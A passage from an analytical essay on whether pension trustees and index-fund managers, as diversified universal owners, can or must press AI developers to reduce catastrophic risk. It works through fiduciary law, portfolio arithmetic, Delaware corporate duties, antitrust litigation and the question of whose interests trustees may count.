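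The law professor Jeffrey Gordon connects this to the standard theory of why investors diversify. Suppose Burger King improves its restaurants and takes customers from McDonald's. An index fund owns both companies, so it gains on one and loses on the other. Diversification cannot remove the risk that everything falls together, which finance textbooks call *systematic* risk. Gordon concludes in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) that index funds should use their votes mainly to reduce that risk and worry much less about whether any one company is well run.

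Gordon's clearest example is a very large bank whose managers refuse an activist investor's demand to take bigger risks for bigger profits. Someone who owned only the bank might side with the activist, but a fund that also owns thousands of other companies should side with the managers, because the bank's collapse could hurt those companies as the collapse of Lehman Brothers did. Gordon also names climate change and, more tentatively, social instability as risks that funds could try to reduce. He argues that ERISA's standard of loyalty permits this, because a safer portfolio is a financial benefit to plan members.

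AI is not on Gordon's list, but a frontier developer may fit his argument better than an oil company. He concedes that no single company's emissions could set off a climate shock, whereas a single bank's failure could set off a financial one. Like a bank, a single developer might cause a disaster by itself if it lost control of a model.

*Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (Quigley 2019) puts rare catastrophes at the centre of the theory, emphasising fat-tailed risks. If most of a fund's expected loss comes from a few enormous events, planning only for ordinary recessions will miss most of the danger. Quigley also distinguishes universal owners, such as pension funds, from "universal managers", the giant firms that run index funds for them. In her view, the managers' incentives discourage them from addressing catastrophic risks, so the owners end up financing conduct that harms them.

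Some investors already hear this argument applied to AI, though usually not to catastrophic risk. A column that Pension Policy International republished as *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks* urges trustees to look beyond each technology company's profits to its effect on the whole economy, but the effect it describes is pollution from powering data centres.

### When a safety measure pays for itself

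Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could delay a new model for several months of extra testing, and that this would reduce the company's value by 5%. Suppose also that all listed companies together are worth $100 trillion, and that an AI disaster would destroy 40% of that value. If the teachers' fund has $5 billion in shares and owns the same fraction of every company, that fraction is 1/20,000.

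The fund's stake in the developer is worth $75 million, so the delay costs it $3.75 million. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the fund's expected loss falls by $20 million (1% of 40% of $5 billion). Since this is more than the delay costs, the trustees should want the delay.

The same reasoning works for any fund that holds the market evenly. Let *s* be the fraction of each company it owns, *M* the value of the whole market, *L* the fraction of that value a disaster would destroy, *Δp* the fall in the probability of disaster, and *C* the measure's cost to company value. The fund gains if

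*s* × *Δp* × *L* × *M* > *s* × *C*

Since *s* appears on both sides, it cancels, leaving

*Δp* × *L* × *M* > *C*

So a small pension fund and a giant one should agree about which safety measures are worth having. In the example, *L* × *M* is $40 trillion and *C* is $75 billion, so the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.19 percentage points. If the measure instead cut the value of every AI company by 5%, and those companies were worth $20 trillion in total, *C* would be $1 trillion and the threshold would be 2.5 percentage points.

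Investors who own less of the market need a much larger reduction in risk. The table assumes that a disaster would cut the value of every share by 40%, and gives the required reduction in risk in percentage points.

| What the investor owns | One developer loses 5% | All AI companies lose 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole market | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Only AI companies | 0.94 | 12.5 |
| Only that developer | 12.5 | 12.5 |

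Whether any real measure could pass these tests depends on how large the risk is without it. Superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and specialists put it at 12%. At 2%, an industry-wide measure that cost 5% would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. At 12%, it would have to remove about a fifth of the risk. The measure at one developer would have to remove about 9% of the risk at the lower estimate and less than 2% at the higher one.

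These thresholds are too low if the disaster is far off. If shares pay out 2% of their value each year, only about 55% of the market's present value comes from payouts more than 30 years away. A disaster 30 years from now would cost today's owners about 22% of the market's value instead of 40%. The threshold for the single developer would rise from 0.19 to 0.34 points.

### Who pays for the campaign

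A fund's size does matter when someone has to persuade the developer. Suppose the delay would lower the risk by 0.25 points, saving the market $100 billion in expected losses at a cost of $75 billion. Shareholders as a whole would gain $25 billion, and the teachers' share would be $1.25 million. If a campaign for the delay costs $500,000 in technical advice, lawyers' fees and letters to other shareholders, the fund should pay for it alone only if the campaign has at least a 40% chance of success. For all the shareholders together, a chance of one in 50,000 would be enough.

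Every fund would therefore prefer another fund to run the campaign, which economists call *free-riding*. This makes it hard to argue that prudence obliges any particular fund to act, since a trustee can reasonably say that her members would pay the whole cost and receive one 20,000th of the benefit.

Most of the gain would go to a large asset manager's clients, though the manager seems better placed to act because it votes on behalf of so many owners. If a manager held 5% of the market, its clients would gain $1.25 billion from the delay. If it charged them 0.05% a year, it would earn about $625,000 more in annual fees. A rival whose fund tracked the same index would get the same boost without spending anything, and could use the savings to charge less.

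Managers' spending is consistent with this. Guerdon Associates' *Index funds' passive investment in stewardship* describes research estimating that index fund managers spend less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship and have no private talks with more than 90% of the companies they hold.

Managers may also have commercial reasons to welcome rapid AI development. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that a senior BlackRock executive called the boom in American data centres a "generational" opportunity for the firm, which manages more than $15 trillion. This somewhat supports Quigley's view that managers and owners want different things, although many pension funds would also like a share of the boom.

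### Directors who must refuse

Even if the trustees persuade other shareholders, the developer's directors may believe the law forbids them to agree. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors over this question. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders are diversified, that its directors therefore owe their duties to diversified investors, and that they had breached those duties by raising Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. Institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Zuckerberg controlled the company with 13.6% of its equity because his shares carry extra votes.

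McRitchie relied on press reports that Meta had put growth ahead of teenagers' mental health and had let its algorithms spread angry and false posts. In 2022 Meta's board also opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on how such practices affect diversified investors. The board pointed to $5 billion in safety spending, and McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back shares in 2021.

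Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the claim in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, so they must try to increase its long-term value but have no duty to protect the shareholders' other investments. Delaware's corporate law governs a large share of America's big public companies.

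If the delay lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, it saves the whole market $400 billion at a cost of $75 billion, but the developer's own share of the avoided loss is only $6 billion. A trustee who considers her whole portfolio should therefore press for the delay, while a director who considers only the company should refuse it. On these assumptions, the two would disagree about any measure that costs the same and lowers the risk by between 0.19 and 12.5 percentage points.

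Rissman, who wrote mainly about pollution and low wages, describes how such a dispute might develop. A trustee concludes that a company's harm to the economy threatens her members, and that even a large fall in the company's shares would barely affect her fund. She asks the board to change course. The board refuses because its duty is to the company, so she campaigns for other shareholders to vote against the directors. Both sides are doing what their duties require. Rissman doubts that such campaigns would work, because a board can decline to accept the resignation of a director who loses the vote. He also says the clash is not imminent.

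Replacing the directors would not solve the problem, since their successors would owe the company the same duty. Investors who specialise in board fights would also be unlikely to help because, as Rissman points out, they make money when the target company's share price rises.

In practice, the conflict may be milder than it looks from the arithmetic. Laster said directors may consider harm to society as far as it affects the company's own long-term value, and he thought a company that became a pariah could not create lasting value for its shareholders. Courts also rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision. A board could therefore approve months of extra testing on the grounds that a serious accident would drive away customers and bring in regulators. Its position would be much weaker if it recorded that the delay was bad for the company but good for its shareholders' other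 investments.

Some scholars would give boards more freedom than that. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that nobody can compel a board to serve diversified investors, but objects that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on whether a board may choose to. Gordon (2023) adds that everyone who buys shares in a large public company knows that diversified institutions own most of it, so nobody should be surprised when the company accommodates them.

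Laster also noted that a company can change its directors' duties through its charter, for instance by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has. But he thought regulation was a better remedy for harm to outsiders. Delaware directors are not allowed to break the law, even when the fine would be smaller than the profit. If a statute required the extra testing, an ordinary company's board would therefore have to do it, whatever it cost the shareholders.

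### What a portfolio leaves out

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, argues that we should expect very little from index funds on climate change, even if they act purely in their own financial interest. One reason is where they invest. In a 2021 summary of the same title for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he describes a simulation of a large Vanguard fund that tracks American shares. The fund bears only part of the damage from carbon emissions because it holds so little in Africa, India, China and the Middle East. According to Gosling, Tallarita also found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have more than half the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

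Geography is probably a smaller problem for AI than for climate change, which does much of its damage in poor countries. A pandemic or the failure of payment networks would hit New York as well as Lagos. But an index measures companies' profits, and most of what people would lose in such a disaster is not profit. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. By the break-even condition, a universal owner would accept a cost of up to $400 billion for this, or $50,000 per life, whereas American regulators have typically used figures above $10 million. Universal owners would therefore turn down many safety measures that the public ought to want.

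Tallarita's second reason is that managers run many funds with conflicting interests. A firm might offer both a whole-market fund and one that holds only AI companies, and it owes a separate duty to the investors in each. As the table shows, an industry-wide measure that lowered the risk by five points would benefit the first fund and hurt the second. A firm that took one position for all its funds would have to act against the interests of some of its investors. This is a serious problem for BlackRock or Vanguard, but less of one for the teachers' trustees, who have one fund and one set of members.

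He also argues that share prices understate climate damage, so a manager who reduces the damage sees little gain in the price. The same is probably true of AI, since analysts hardly discuss disasters. But a pension fund that plans to hold its shares for 40 years benefits if the disaster doesn't happen, even if share prices don't reflect the lower risk.

Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, questions whether financially motivated investors would want their index fund managers to attempt such stewardship, given the many practical obstacles to raising a portfolio's value through a manager's votes.

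### The climate record

Gosling proposes two tests for whether universal ownership justifies action on an issue. First, there must be a credible, evidence-based case that reducing the risk would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns. Second, there must be evidence that investors can reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs.

He applies them to many investors' goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C and finds problems with both. In all the studies he cites, the world economy would be 2% to 13% richer in 2100 if warming stayed below 2°C than if it reached 3°C. The further gain from staying below 1.5°C is smaller, with a median of about 2%, and it is uncertain whether this would make up for the cost to investors. He also concludes from the research that investors can do very little to affect the climate. Gordon is more hopeful, and cites a 2021 study as evidence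 that pressure from the three largest index fund managers reduced companies' emissions.

AI does worse on Gosling's first test, because the 40% loss and the one-point reduction in the examples above are only assumptions. AI has an advantage on the second test, because investors would need to influence only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of emitters. But there is no record of investors making an AI company safer, so the small number of developers is a reason for hope more than evidence that investors could do it.

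Gosling advises climate investors to set modest goals. They should encourage companies to change as far as the companies' own financial success allows, and support better policy, but not rearrange their portfolios as if the world were going to meet its climate targets. A trustee who followed this advice on AI would ask Alphabet to publish its safety tests but would probably not ask it to stop training models. Gosling adds that fiduciaries need a sincere and well-grounded belief that their goal serves their members and that they can help achieve it. A trustee who studies AI risk carefully and decides that nothing she could do would help therefore has a good reason not to act.

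### An index that depends on AI

The break-even condition includes only the cost to AI companies. But a safety measure that slowed AI down might also hurt the companies that use AI. A bank that expected to automate its paperwork next year would have to keep paying people to do it, and a drug company might find new medicines later. If delay at the leading developer took 1% off the $80 trillion of shares outside the AI industry, the market would lose another $800 billion. To break even, the measure would then have to lower the chance of disaster by about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.19.

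A universal owner therefore has a stake in both AI's success and its safety. This can make a diversified fund less cautious than the public would like, because its members collect the gains as shareholders, while some of the people who lose their jobs to AI own no shares. Gordon makes a related point about universal owners in general, that share ownership is too uneven for a portfolio to reflect everyone's interests.

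But the objection applies mainly to measures that delay useful products. Better security against model theft costs the developer money but doesn't make the bank wait, and the same is true of a test environment that a model cannot escape. A serious accident might also delay AI more than the precautions would, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island. The trustees would do better to judge each measure separately than to decide whether they are for or against faster AI.

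### Rivals outside the portfolio

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that diversified investors should rationally want fossil fuel companies to cut their emissions. In one of her examples, which Gordon summarises, shareholders get ExxonMobil to cut production massively. The fuel it sells accounts for about 1% of the world's carbon emissions, and the benefit to the rest of a diversified portfolio outweighs even a sharp fall in Exxon's own shares. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock replied that other producers, including state-owned ones, might pump the missing oil, in which case the investors would have lost money on Exxon without any benefit to the climate.

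The same could happen in AI. If a listed developer delayed its model, customers might move to a privately held American company or a Chinese one. If this undid three-quarters of the safety benefit, the delay would have to lower the risk at that developer by 0.75 points instead of 0.19 to justify its cost. If the rival were more careless, the total risk might rise, and then the delay would not be justified even if it cost nothing.

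Some of the lost business would go to developers that the fund also owns, as in the Burger King example. If half of the developer's $75 billion loss became a gain for other listed companies, the portfolio would lose only $37.5 billion, and the threshold would halve. This shift makes restraint cheaper for a universal owner, but it does not make the world safer unless those other developers are at least as careful.

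How much rivals matter also depends on what the trustees ask for. If an oil company cuts production, a competitor can quickly fill the gap in the market. Securing a model's code more tightly leaves no such gap, although it costs money that a rival might spend on a better product. For measures that do slow a company down, the natural solution is to ask every developer to adopt them together. Gordon recommends something similar for climate change, suggesting that a fund apply one policy to a whole industry. However, asking developers to act together also exposes investors to the greatest legal risk.

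### Antitrust law

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. Two more states joined later. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the three managers had agreed to use their shares in coal companies to push them to produce less, and that this raised prices. The states sued under the Clayton Act, which restricts buying or using shares in ways that may reduce competition, and the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. They also argued that concern about the climate did not excuse an illegal agreement.

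Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. He cited as evidence of an agreement that the managers had joined the same climate initiatives at around the same time, made similar public commitments, and voted against directors of coal companies that disclosed too little about climate risk. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), lists the managers' talks with coal executives among the conduct the court relied on. These are all ordinary forms of stewardship. But he ruled only that the states' claims were plausible. ESG Today reports that Kernodle found no direct evidence of a conspiracy, called the circumstantial evidence "a close call" and warned that the states might fail to prove their case.

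Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) also restricts, for five years, how Vanguard may behave as a shareholder in American companies. Vanguard may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, propose resolutions, nominate directors, or threaten to sell shares to get its way. It must also leave the PRI, the investor network that helped develop the modern reading of fiduciary duty.

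Under those terms, Vanguard can still ask an AI developer how its board oversees risk and whether the developer discloses material dangers. But Vanguard agreed to pursue such topics to protect long-term value "at the particular company in question", the single-company view Laster took in *McRitchie*. It could not press a developer to delay a model for the sake of the other companies in its funds. The restrictions do not cover funds that outside firms manage for Vanguard or funds based abroad.

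BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the court to dismiss many of the claims, arguing that people who buy electricity are too far removed from the coal market to have been harmed by it. Texas has since elected a new attorney general, the Democrat Nathan Johnson (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He might take a different view of the suit, but twelve other states are also pursuing it.

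The managers' critics have a reasonable worry, because an investor that owns every company in an industry would often earn more if they all produced less and charged more. Kahan and Rock, in a passage Laster quotes, call this the "dark side" of managing companies for diversified shareholders. Gordon answers that preventing an economic disaster helps consumers as well as shareholders, and that each manager can make its own decisions without an agreement. This is a good argument about what antitrust policy should be, but it is less reassuring as a defence in court, because slower AI development might mean worse products or higher prices now, while the disaster it is meant to prevent remains hypothetical.

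On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought a claim of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

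The subscribers may struggle to show that they lost anything. A court recently rejected Michigan's comparable claim that oil companies had conspired to delay cleaner energy and so raised prices. The court was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused people to pay more (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). A chatbot subscriber would likewise have to show that a slowdown happened, that it came from an agreement, and that it made her subscription worse or more expensive.

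The subscribers did not sue any investors, but common owners have reason to be careful. American antitrust law recognises "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier or customer rather than directly. An investor could look like the hub if it owned shares in several developers and asked each to pause on the same terms, while assuring each that the others would pause too. It would be safer for the investor to ask each company about its own security and accident record, and to decide its votes independently.

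So the requests that carry the least legal risk are also the easiest for rivals to undermine. A coordinated pause would deal better with rivals but might be illegal. Investors could avoid this dilemma by asking for a safety law, which would bind private developers as well as listed ones. Antitrust law has generally left businesses free to lobby together for new laws since a Supreme Court decision in 1961. But Rissman expects pension funds to hesitate over lobbying too, because it costs money and might fail.

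## Whose interests count, and over what period

A universal owner, such as a large teachers' pension fund, measures an AI disaster by how far it would lower share prices. The teachers whose savings it invests would probably care more about whether they and their families survived. Whether trustees may act on that concern, or only on financial returns, depends on how the law defines beneficiaries' interests.

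### Best interests, financial interests and sole interest

British regulations tell pension trustees to invest in the "best interests" of members. Pension Policy International stresses that the regulations don't include the word "financial", and argues that lawyers added it by interpretation. This is correct about the wording, but the missing word makes less difference than it seems to, because judges decide what members' best interests are by looking at what the trust is for. Megarry did so in *Cowan v Scargill* when he held that the best interests of people in a pension scheme are normally financial. In *Merchant Navy Ratings Pension Fund Trustees v Stena Line* (2015), Sarah Asplin went further and held that trustees have no free-standing duty to pursue members' best interests, and must start from the purpose of the trust, which for a pension scheme is to pay pensions.

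Since July 2021, Australian law has required trustees of superannuation funds, the country's compulsory workplace pensions, to act in members' "best *financial* interests". The previous wording was "best interests".

The American *sole interest* rule also forbids mixed motives. Suppose a trustee who volunteers for an AI safety charity votes for a shareholder resolution that would help both the charity's cause and the fund. A British court would mostly ask whether the vote was good for members, while an American court could find a breach even if the vote was good for them. The British regulations also use the phrase "sole interest", but only where trustees have a potential conflict.

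| Standard | Example | Can a trustee vote for AI safety tests because members want to live? |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | British workplace schemes | Arguably, if the vote costs the fund little |
| Best financial interests | Australian superannuation | No, but she can if the tests protect members' savings |
| Sole interest | American private plans | No, and if she votes to protect their savings, she can have no other motive |

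The requirement that pension trustees act solely in members' interests is not quite literal. California's constitution lists keeping employers' contributions low among the purposes of its public pension boards, although members come first. This gives the state's taxpayers, who help fund those contributions, a small place in the trustees' duties, but it doesn't extend to people elsewhere.

### The world that members retire into

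In March 2025 the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and the pension provider NatWest Cushon argued for a broader view of what counts as a financial factor, because two pensioners with the same £20,000 a year can live very differently depending on whether they can find a doctor and whether the power stays on. Pensions Age's *'Groundbreaking' legal opinion provides further clarity on fiduciary duty rules* reports their view that trustees may reasonably consider members' future standard of living, including healthcare, clean energy, infrastructure and the tax base that pays for public services. According to Corporate Adviser's *New Eversheds fiduciary duty opinion*, there must be a "tangible causal link" between the investment and members' living standards.

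An AI disaster would lower living standards, but the opinion calls for a link between the trustees' decision and the members' lives. A trustee would have to show that her vote or purchase made the disaster less likely. The miners' union failed to show a comparable link in *Cowan*.

MPs then tried to settle the matter by statute. In December 2025 Liam Byrne proposed an amendment that would have let trustees consider systemic risks, effects on scheme members' standards of living, and members' views. Granville Smith reports in *Clarification on pension trustee investment duties* that Byrne said the unclear law was stopping trustees from investing in "the living standards on which those members will one day rely". The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, offered statutory guidance instead.

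The debate also showed why some people distrust the idea. Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2025) records a speech by the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan, who wanted pension money moved out of fossil fuels and some arms companies and into green technology and social housing. Eversheds and NatWest Cushon hoped their opinion would bring more investment into British private markets. Each of these aims might raise somebody's standard of living, so trustees who could justify any of them by citing living standards would be hard to hold to account.

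The Lords voted down the guidance clause by 225 to 202 in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *A Step Back?* (2026) quotes one opponent who asked what would stop the definition of members' best interests from "shifting over time to reflect political priorities". Three days after the vote, the government told the Lords it would press ahead anyway, according to Parallel Parliament.

The British government published draft guidance for pension trustees on 5 November 2026. Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the draft lets trustees consider what retirement will cost members and how much their pensions will buy, if there is "a credible financial connection" to the scheme's investments. The draft lists "technological developments", along with climate change and the loss of nature, among the things that may be financially material. It also encourages trustees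 to consider risks that are uncertain or hard to quantify. A British trustee could use this guidance to argue that an AI disaster might double the cost of living and so halve what a pension buys.

But she could not use it to make a reluctant colleague agree. The Conservative MP Peter Bedford asked the government whether the guidance put members' financial interests first. Bell replied on 23 November that ESG factors are relevant "where trustees consider them financially material" and that the guidance creates no new duties or liabilities (UK Parliament, *Pension Funds*, 2026). Bedford then asked what legal advice the department had on whether trustees would be in breach for declining to act on unquantifiable ESG factors. In an answer UK Parliament published on 27 November, Bell left trustees to use their own judgment and did not say whether they would be in breach. Slaughter and May's *Pensions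 Essentials* (2026) had suggested in January that the guidance might go beyond what trustees currently need to consider, but Bell's answers make that unlikely. In its July edition, the firm expected a final version in early 2027.

### Older and younger members

Trustees must also treat members of different ages fairly. Lawyers call this the duty of *impartiality*, or even-handedness. Trustees must not ignore one group's interests to favour another's, but the results for each group need not be equal.

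New York City nearly went bankrupt in 1975, and the trustees of its teachers' pension fund agreed to buy $860 million of city bonds that few other investors wanted. Retired teachers sued because the bonds put their pensions at risk. In *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978), a federal judge sided with the trustees. The city paid most of the fund's contributions, and without them the fund could have run out of money within about a decade, leaving nothing for teachers who had yet to retire, to whom the trustees also owed a duty. The judge also found that the trustees had bought the bonds to protect the fund, not to save teachers' jobs or help the public.

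Young savers have since used similar reasoning about climate change. Mark McVeigh, a council worker in Brisbane, was in his twenties when he sued the Australian superannuation fund REST in 2018. He could not draw his pension until 2055, and he argued that REST had failed to manage the climate risks to his savings or tell him enough about those risks. *McVeigh v REST* settled in November 2020, just before the trial. REST accepted that climate change was a material, direct and current financial risk, and adopted a goal of net zero emissions for its portfolio by 2050. The settlement showed that a large fund would rather concede the point than fight it in court, but it set no precedent. McVeigh sued under the old "best interests" wording, but an argument about the value of his savings should still work under the new wording.

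In October 2025 four young Canadians sued the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the national pension fund. None of them plans to retire until after 2050. They say the board's modelling drastically underestimates the financial risks of climate change. CCLI's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026) describes their claims under the duties of prudence, loyalty and impartiality. Pension Policy International says this is the first climate case in the world to challenge a pension fund's investment manager over fairness between generations. The Climate Litigation Database's *Aliya Hirji, Travis Olson, Ravneet Singh et Chloe Tse v. Canada Pension* lists the case as pending.

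Benefits Canada quotes one of them, 20-year-old Aliya Hirji: "I want to retire on a stable pension into a livable future." All of the legal standards cover the stable pension. The board's statute requires it to act in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries, but also to seek the maximum rate of return "without undue risk of loss", so the livable future probably counts only as far as it affects the pension.

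*Discounting* makes it harder for the young to win such arguments. An actuary converts a future sum into today's money by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years. Suppose a disaster would cost a 25-year-old teacher $1 million when she is 85. The loss counts as about $17,300 today at 7%, roughly the return American public funds assume, and about $170,000 at 3%.

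This need not be unfair to her. If the trustees invest $17,300 now at 7%, it will grow to $1 million in time to cover the loss. But a disaster that ruins the economy would also ruin those savings, so trustees should discount its damage at a much lower rate than 7%.

The generational argument is weaker for AI than for climate change if the danger comes soon. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, is for the next decade. A disaster within ten years would hit most of the retired teachers as well as the young ones, and even at a 7% discount rate, a loss ten years away counts for half its size. The argument is stronger if the danger persists. With a 1% chance of disaster every year, a 25-year-old who would otherwise live to 90 has a 48% chance of experiencing at least one, compared with less than 10% for an 80-year-old. If AI goes well, though, the younger teacher has far longer to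 enjoy the benefits.

### Extinction and the funding ratio

The teachers' fund is a *defined-benefit* plan, which promises each member a set pension for life. Trustees judge the health of such a plan by its *funding ratio*, which is its assets divided by the present value of the pensions it owes. If the fund has $10 billion and owes $12.5 billion, its ratio is 80%.

Now suppose that someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a tenth of the members but, implausibly, doesn't affect share prices. Ignoring payments to widows and widowers, the fund now owes $11.25 billion and its ratio has risen to 89%. The fund's accounts would show an improvement even though the trustees would be horrified. Pension funds already treat members' long lives as a financial danger, called *longevity risk*. In 2014 BT's pension scheme insured £16 billion of its pension promises against it.

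If everyone died, the fund would have no usable assets and would owe nothing. It would therefore have no deficit, and its ratio of assets to liabilities would be undefined.

The result is stranger before the disaster, when a higher estimate of the risk can make the fund look healthier. If an actuary adds a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction to her mortality tables, and the average pension payment is due in 15 years, the present value of what the fund owes falls by about 7%, to $11.6 billion. If share prices don't reflect the risk, the assets are still worth $10 billion, and the funded ratio rises to 86%. The state could then use her figures to justify paying less into the fund.

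The ratio measures whether a fund can pay its debts, and nobody uses it to measure how well members are doing. No court would treat members' deaths as a benefit to them. The improvement in the ratio when members die is also specific to defined-benefit plans. A worker's 401(k) account doesn't grow when she dies, and the money goes to her heirs, but the balance doesn't reflect the loss of her life either. Financial value is a good stand-in for people's interests when they will be alive to spend the money and the main uncertainty is how much they will have. It therefore works well for a copyright suit or a market crash, but not for extinction, where most of what people would lose isn't financial.

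A "best interests" reading would partly fix this. Staying alive is one of a teacher's most important interests, and under that reading a trustee could say so openly instead of presenting the concern as a forecast of returns. But teachers also have an interest in not dying of cancer, and few would want trustees to spend their pensions on cancer research. If trustees could do anything that might keep members alive, the purpose of the trust would hardly limit them.

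A narrower version, limited to how the fund votes the AI company shares it already owns, is easier to defend. If two votes are about equally good for returns, choosing the one that better protects members' lives costs members almost nothing. In Britain, the Law Commission's test for non-financial factors would probably allow this, though it would not require it. In the United States, the Labor Department has proposed abolishing the tiebreaker, which is the closest equivalent for private plans.

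### People outside the fund

Even the widest of these readings covers only the fund's members. If the fund has 200,000 members, they make up one in 40,000 people alive. The trustees owe nothing to the teachers' students or the students' parents, although an AI catastrophe would kill them too.

Hardly any trustees represent people in countries with small pension systems. Nigeria's pension funds held roughly $15 billion at the end of 2024, for a country of more than 220 million people, while the fund for California's public employees held more than 30 times as much for about two million members. Future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, have no claim on trustees, except for those who will one day join a fund that is still open.

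Walkate and Stewart think it exceedingly unlikely that fiduciary duty will ever require investors to address systemic problems that pose no identifiable risk to their portfolios. They also point out that investment institutions have no democratic mandate. This is the best defence of the limit, because trustees who owed a duty to all humanity could justify almost any use of their members' savings, and humanity could not dismiss them. But it only explains why trustees are the wrong people to protect outsiders, who still need protection from someone else.

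Charities have more freedom because their purposes can include benefiting strangers. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two English charities with environmental aims asked the High Court to approve an investment policy that was in line with the Paris climate agreement and would rule out more than half of publicly traded companies. The judge, Michael Green, approved it and held that charity trustees may exclude investments they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes, as long as they weigh the conflict against any likely financial loss.

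A charity that works to prevent pandemics could use the reasoning in *Butler-Sloss* to refuse shares in an AI company whose models help people design viruses. An opera charity would struggle to do so, because the ruling concerned a specific conflict between certain investments and two charities' aims, whereas human extinction would end every charitable purpose, including opera. The ruling also gives trustees discretion, so a charity can usually keep the shares if it prefers.

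Defenders of the fiduciary approach can reply that the gap matters little for this danger, because trustees cannot save 200,000 teachers from extinction without saving everyone else. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in *Withers*, where the trustees bought the bonds only for their members' sake, but millions of other New Yorkers also gained when the city avoided bankruptcy.

The reply is right about who benefits, but the trustees would still do too little. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, that saves 0.2 lives among the fund's members and 8,000 worldwide. If a life is worth $10 million, trustees who counted their members' lives would pay up to $2 million for a measure worth $80 billion to the world's population. Under American law they could not count the lives. The New York trustees bought $860 million of bonds because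 their fund depended on the city, but few pension funds depend so directly on one AI company's behaviour.

The reply also assumes that the catastrophe would harm everyone. An AI-assisted attack on a poor country's power grid and food supply could kill millions of people there and barely affect an index fund. Trustees would have little financial reason to prevent it, and might even prefer a developer that tested its riskiest products in places where the fund had no members and few investments.

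The interests of members and later generations can also differ. An 80-year-old teacher with heart disease might reasonably accept a higher risk of extinction if faster AI could bring a cure in time for her. Someone born in 2100 would gain much less from faster AI and could lose her whole life. A measure that only postpones a disaster can also fully satisfy the trustees. If stricter testing moved a catastrophe from 2080 to 2130, it would spare every teacher now in the fund but not the people alive in 2130.

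## Which AI investors owe the duty, and what power they have

Premise 4 is that the investors who finance AI firms owe a fiduciary duty to someone and have power over the firms. The teachers' trustees owe such a duty but have hardly any power, because they own a tiny fraction of any AI company. Many of the people with real power over AI companies owe no such duty.

### Where the money comes from

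Pension funds can invest directly in an AI developer. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a $13 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in September 2025. Its managers chose that investment and must answer for it to the plan's members. More often the money goes through an index fund. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would "effectively index" the big AI companies, meaning they would own some of each rather than try to pick a winner. The pension trustees and the index manager still owe fiduciary duties, but neither decides whether Anthropic in particular is a prudent investment.

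Venture capital funds supply much of the money before a company goes public. A pension fund usually invests in one as a *limited partner* and leaves the decisions to the manager, the *general partner*. Many of these funds are Delaware partnerships, and Delaware law lets a partnership agreement narrow or remove the general partner's fiduciary duties. The agreement can't remove the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one partner from using the contract to cheat the others. Federal law also imposes a duty on investment advisers that clients can't waive entirely, but its requirements depend heavily on what the clients agreed to. ERISA's stricter rules seldom apply to venture managers, who can avoid them by keeping private pension plans and similar investors below 25% of the fund, or by negotiating enough management rights in the companies they invest in.

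An agreement could therefore let a manager back a reckless AI company because it might return fifty times its cost, even if the company endangered everything else the teachers owned. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that venture capitalists invest in many companies hoping for one or two enormous successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risk. The teachers' trustees owe their full duty when they decide whether to sign the agreement. They could ask for a *side letter*, an extra agreement with one investor, requiring the manager to report on AI safety. But the most successful venture funds turn investors away, so a single pension fund may have little bargaining power.

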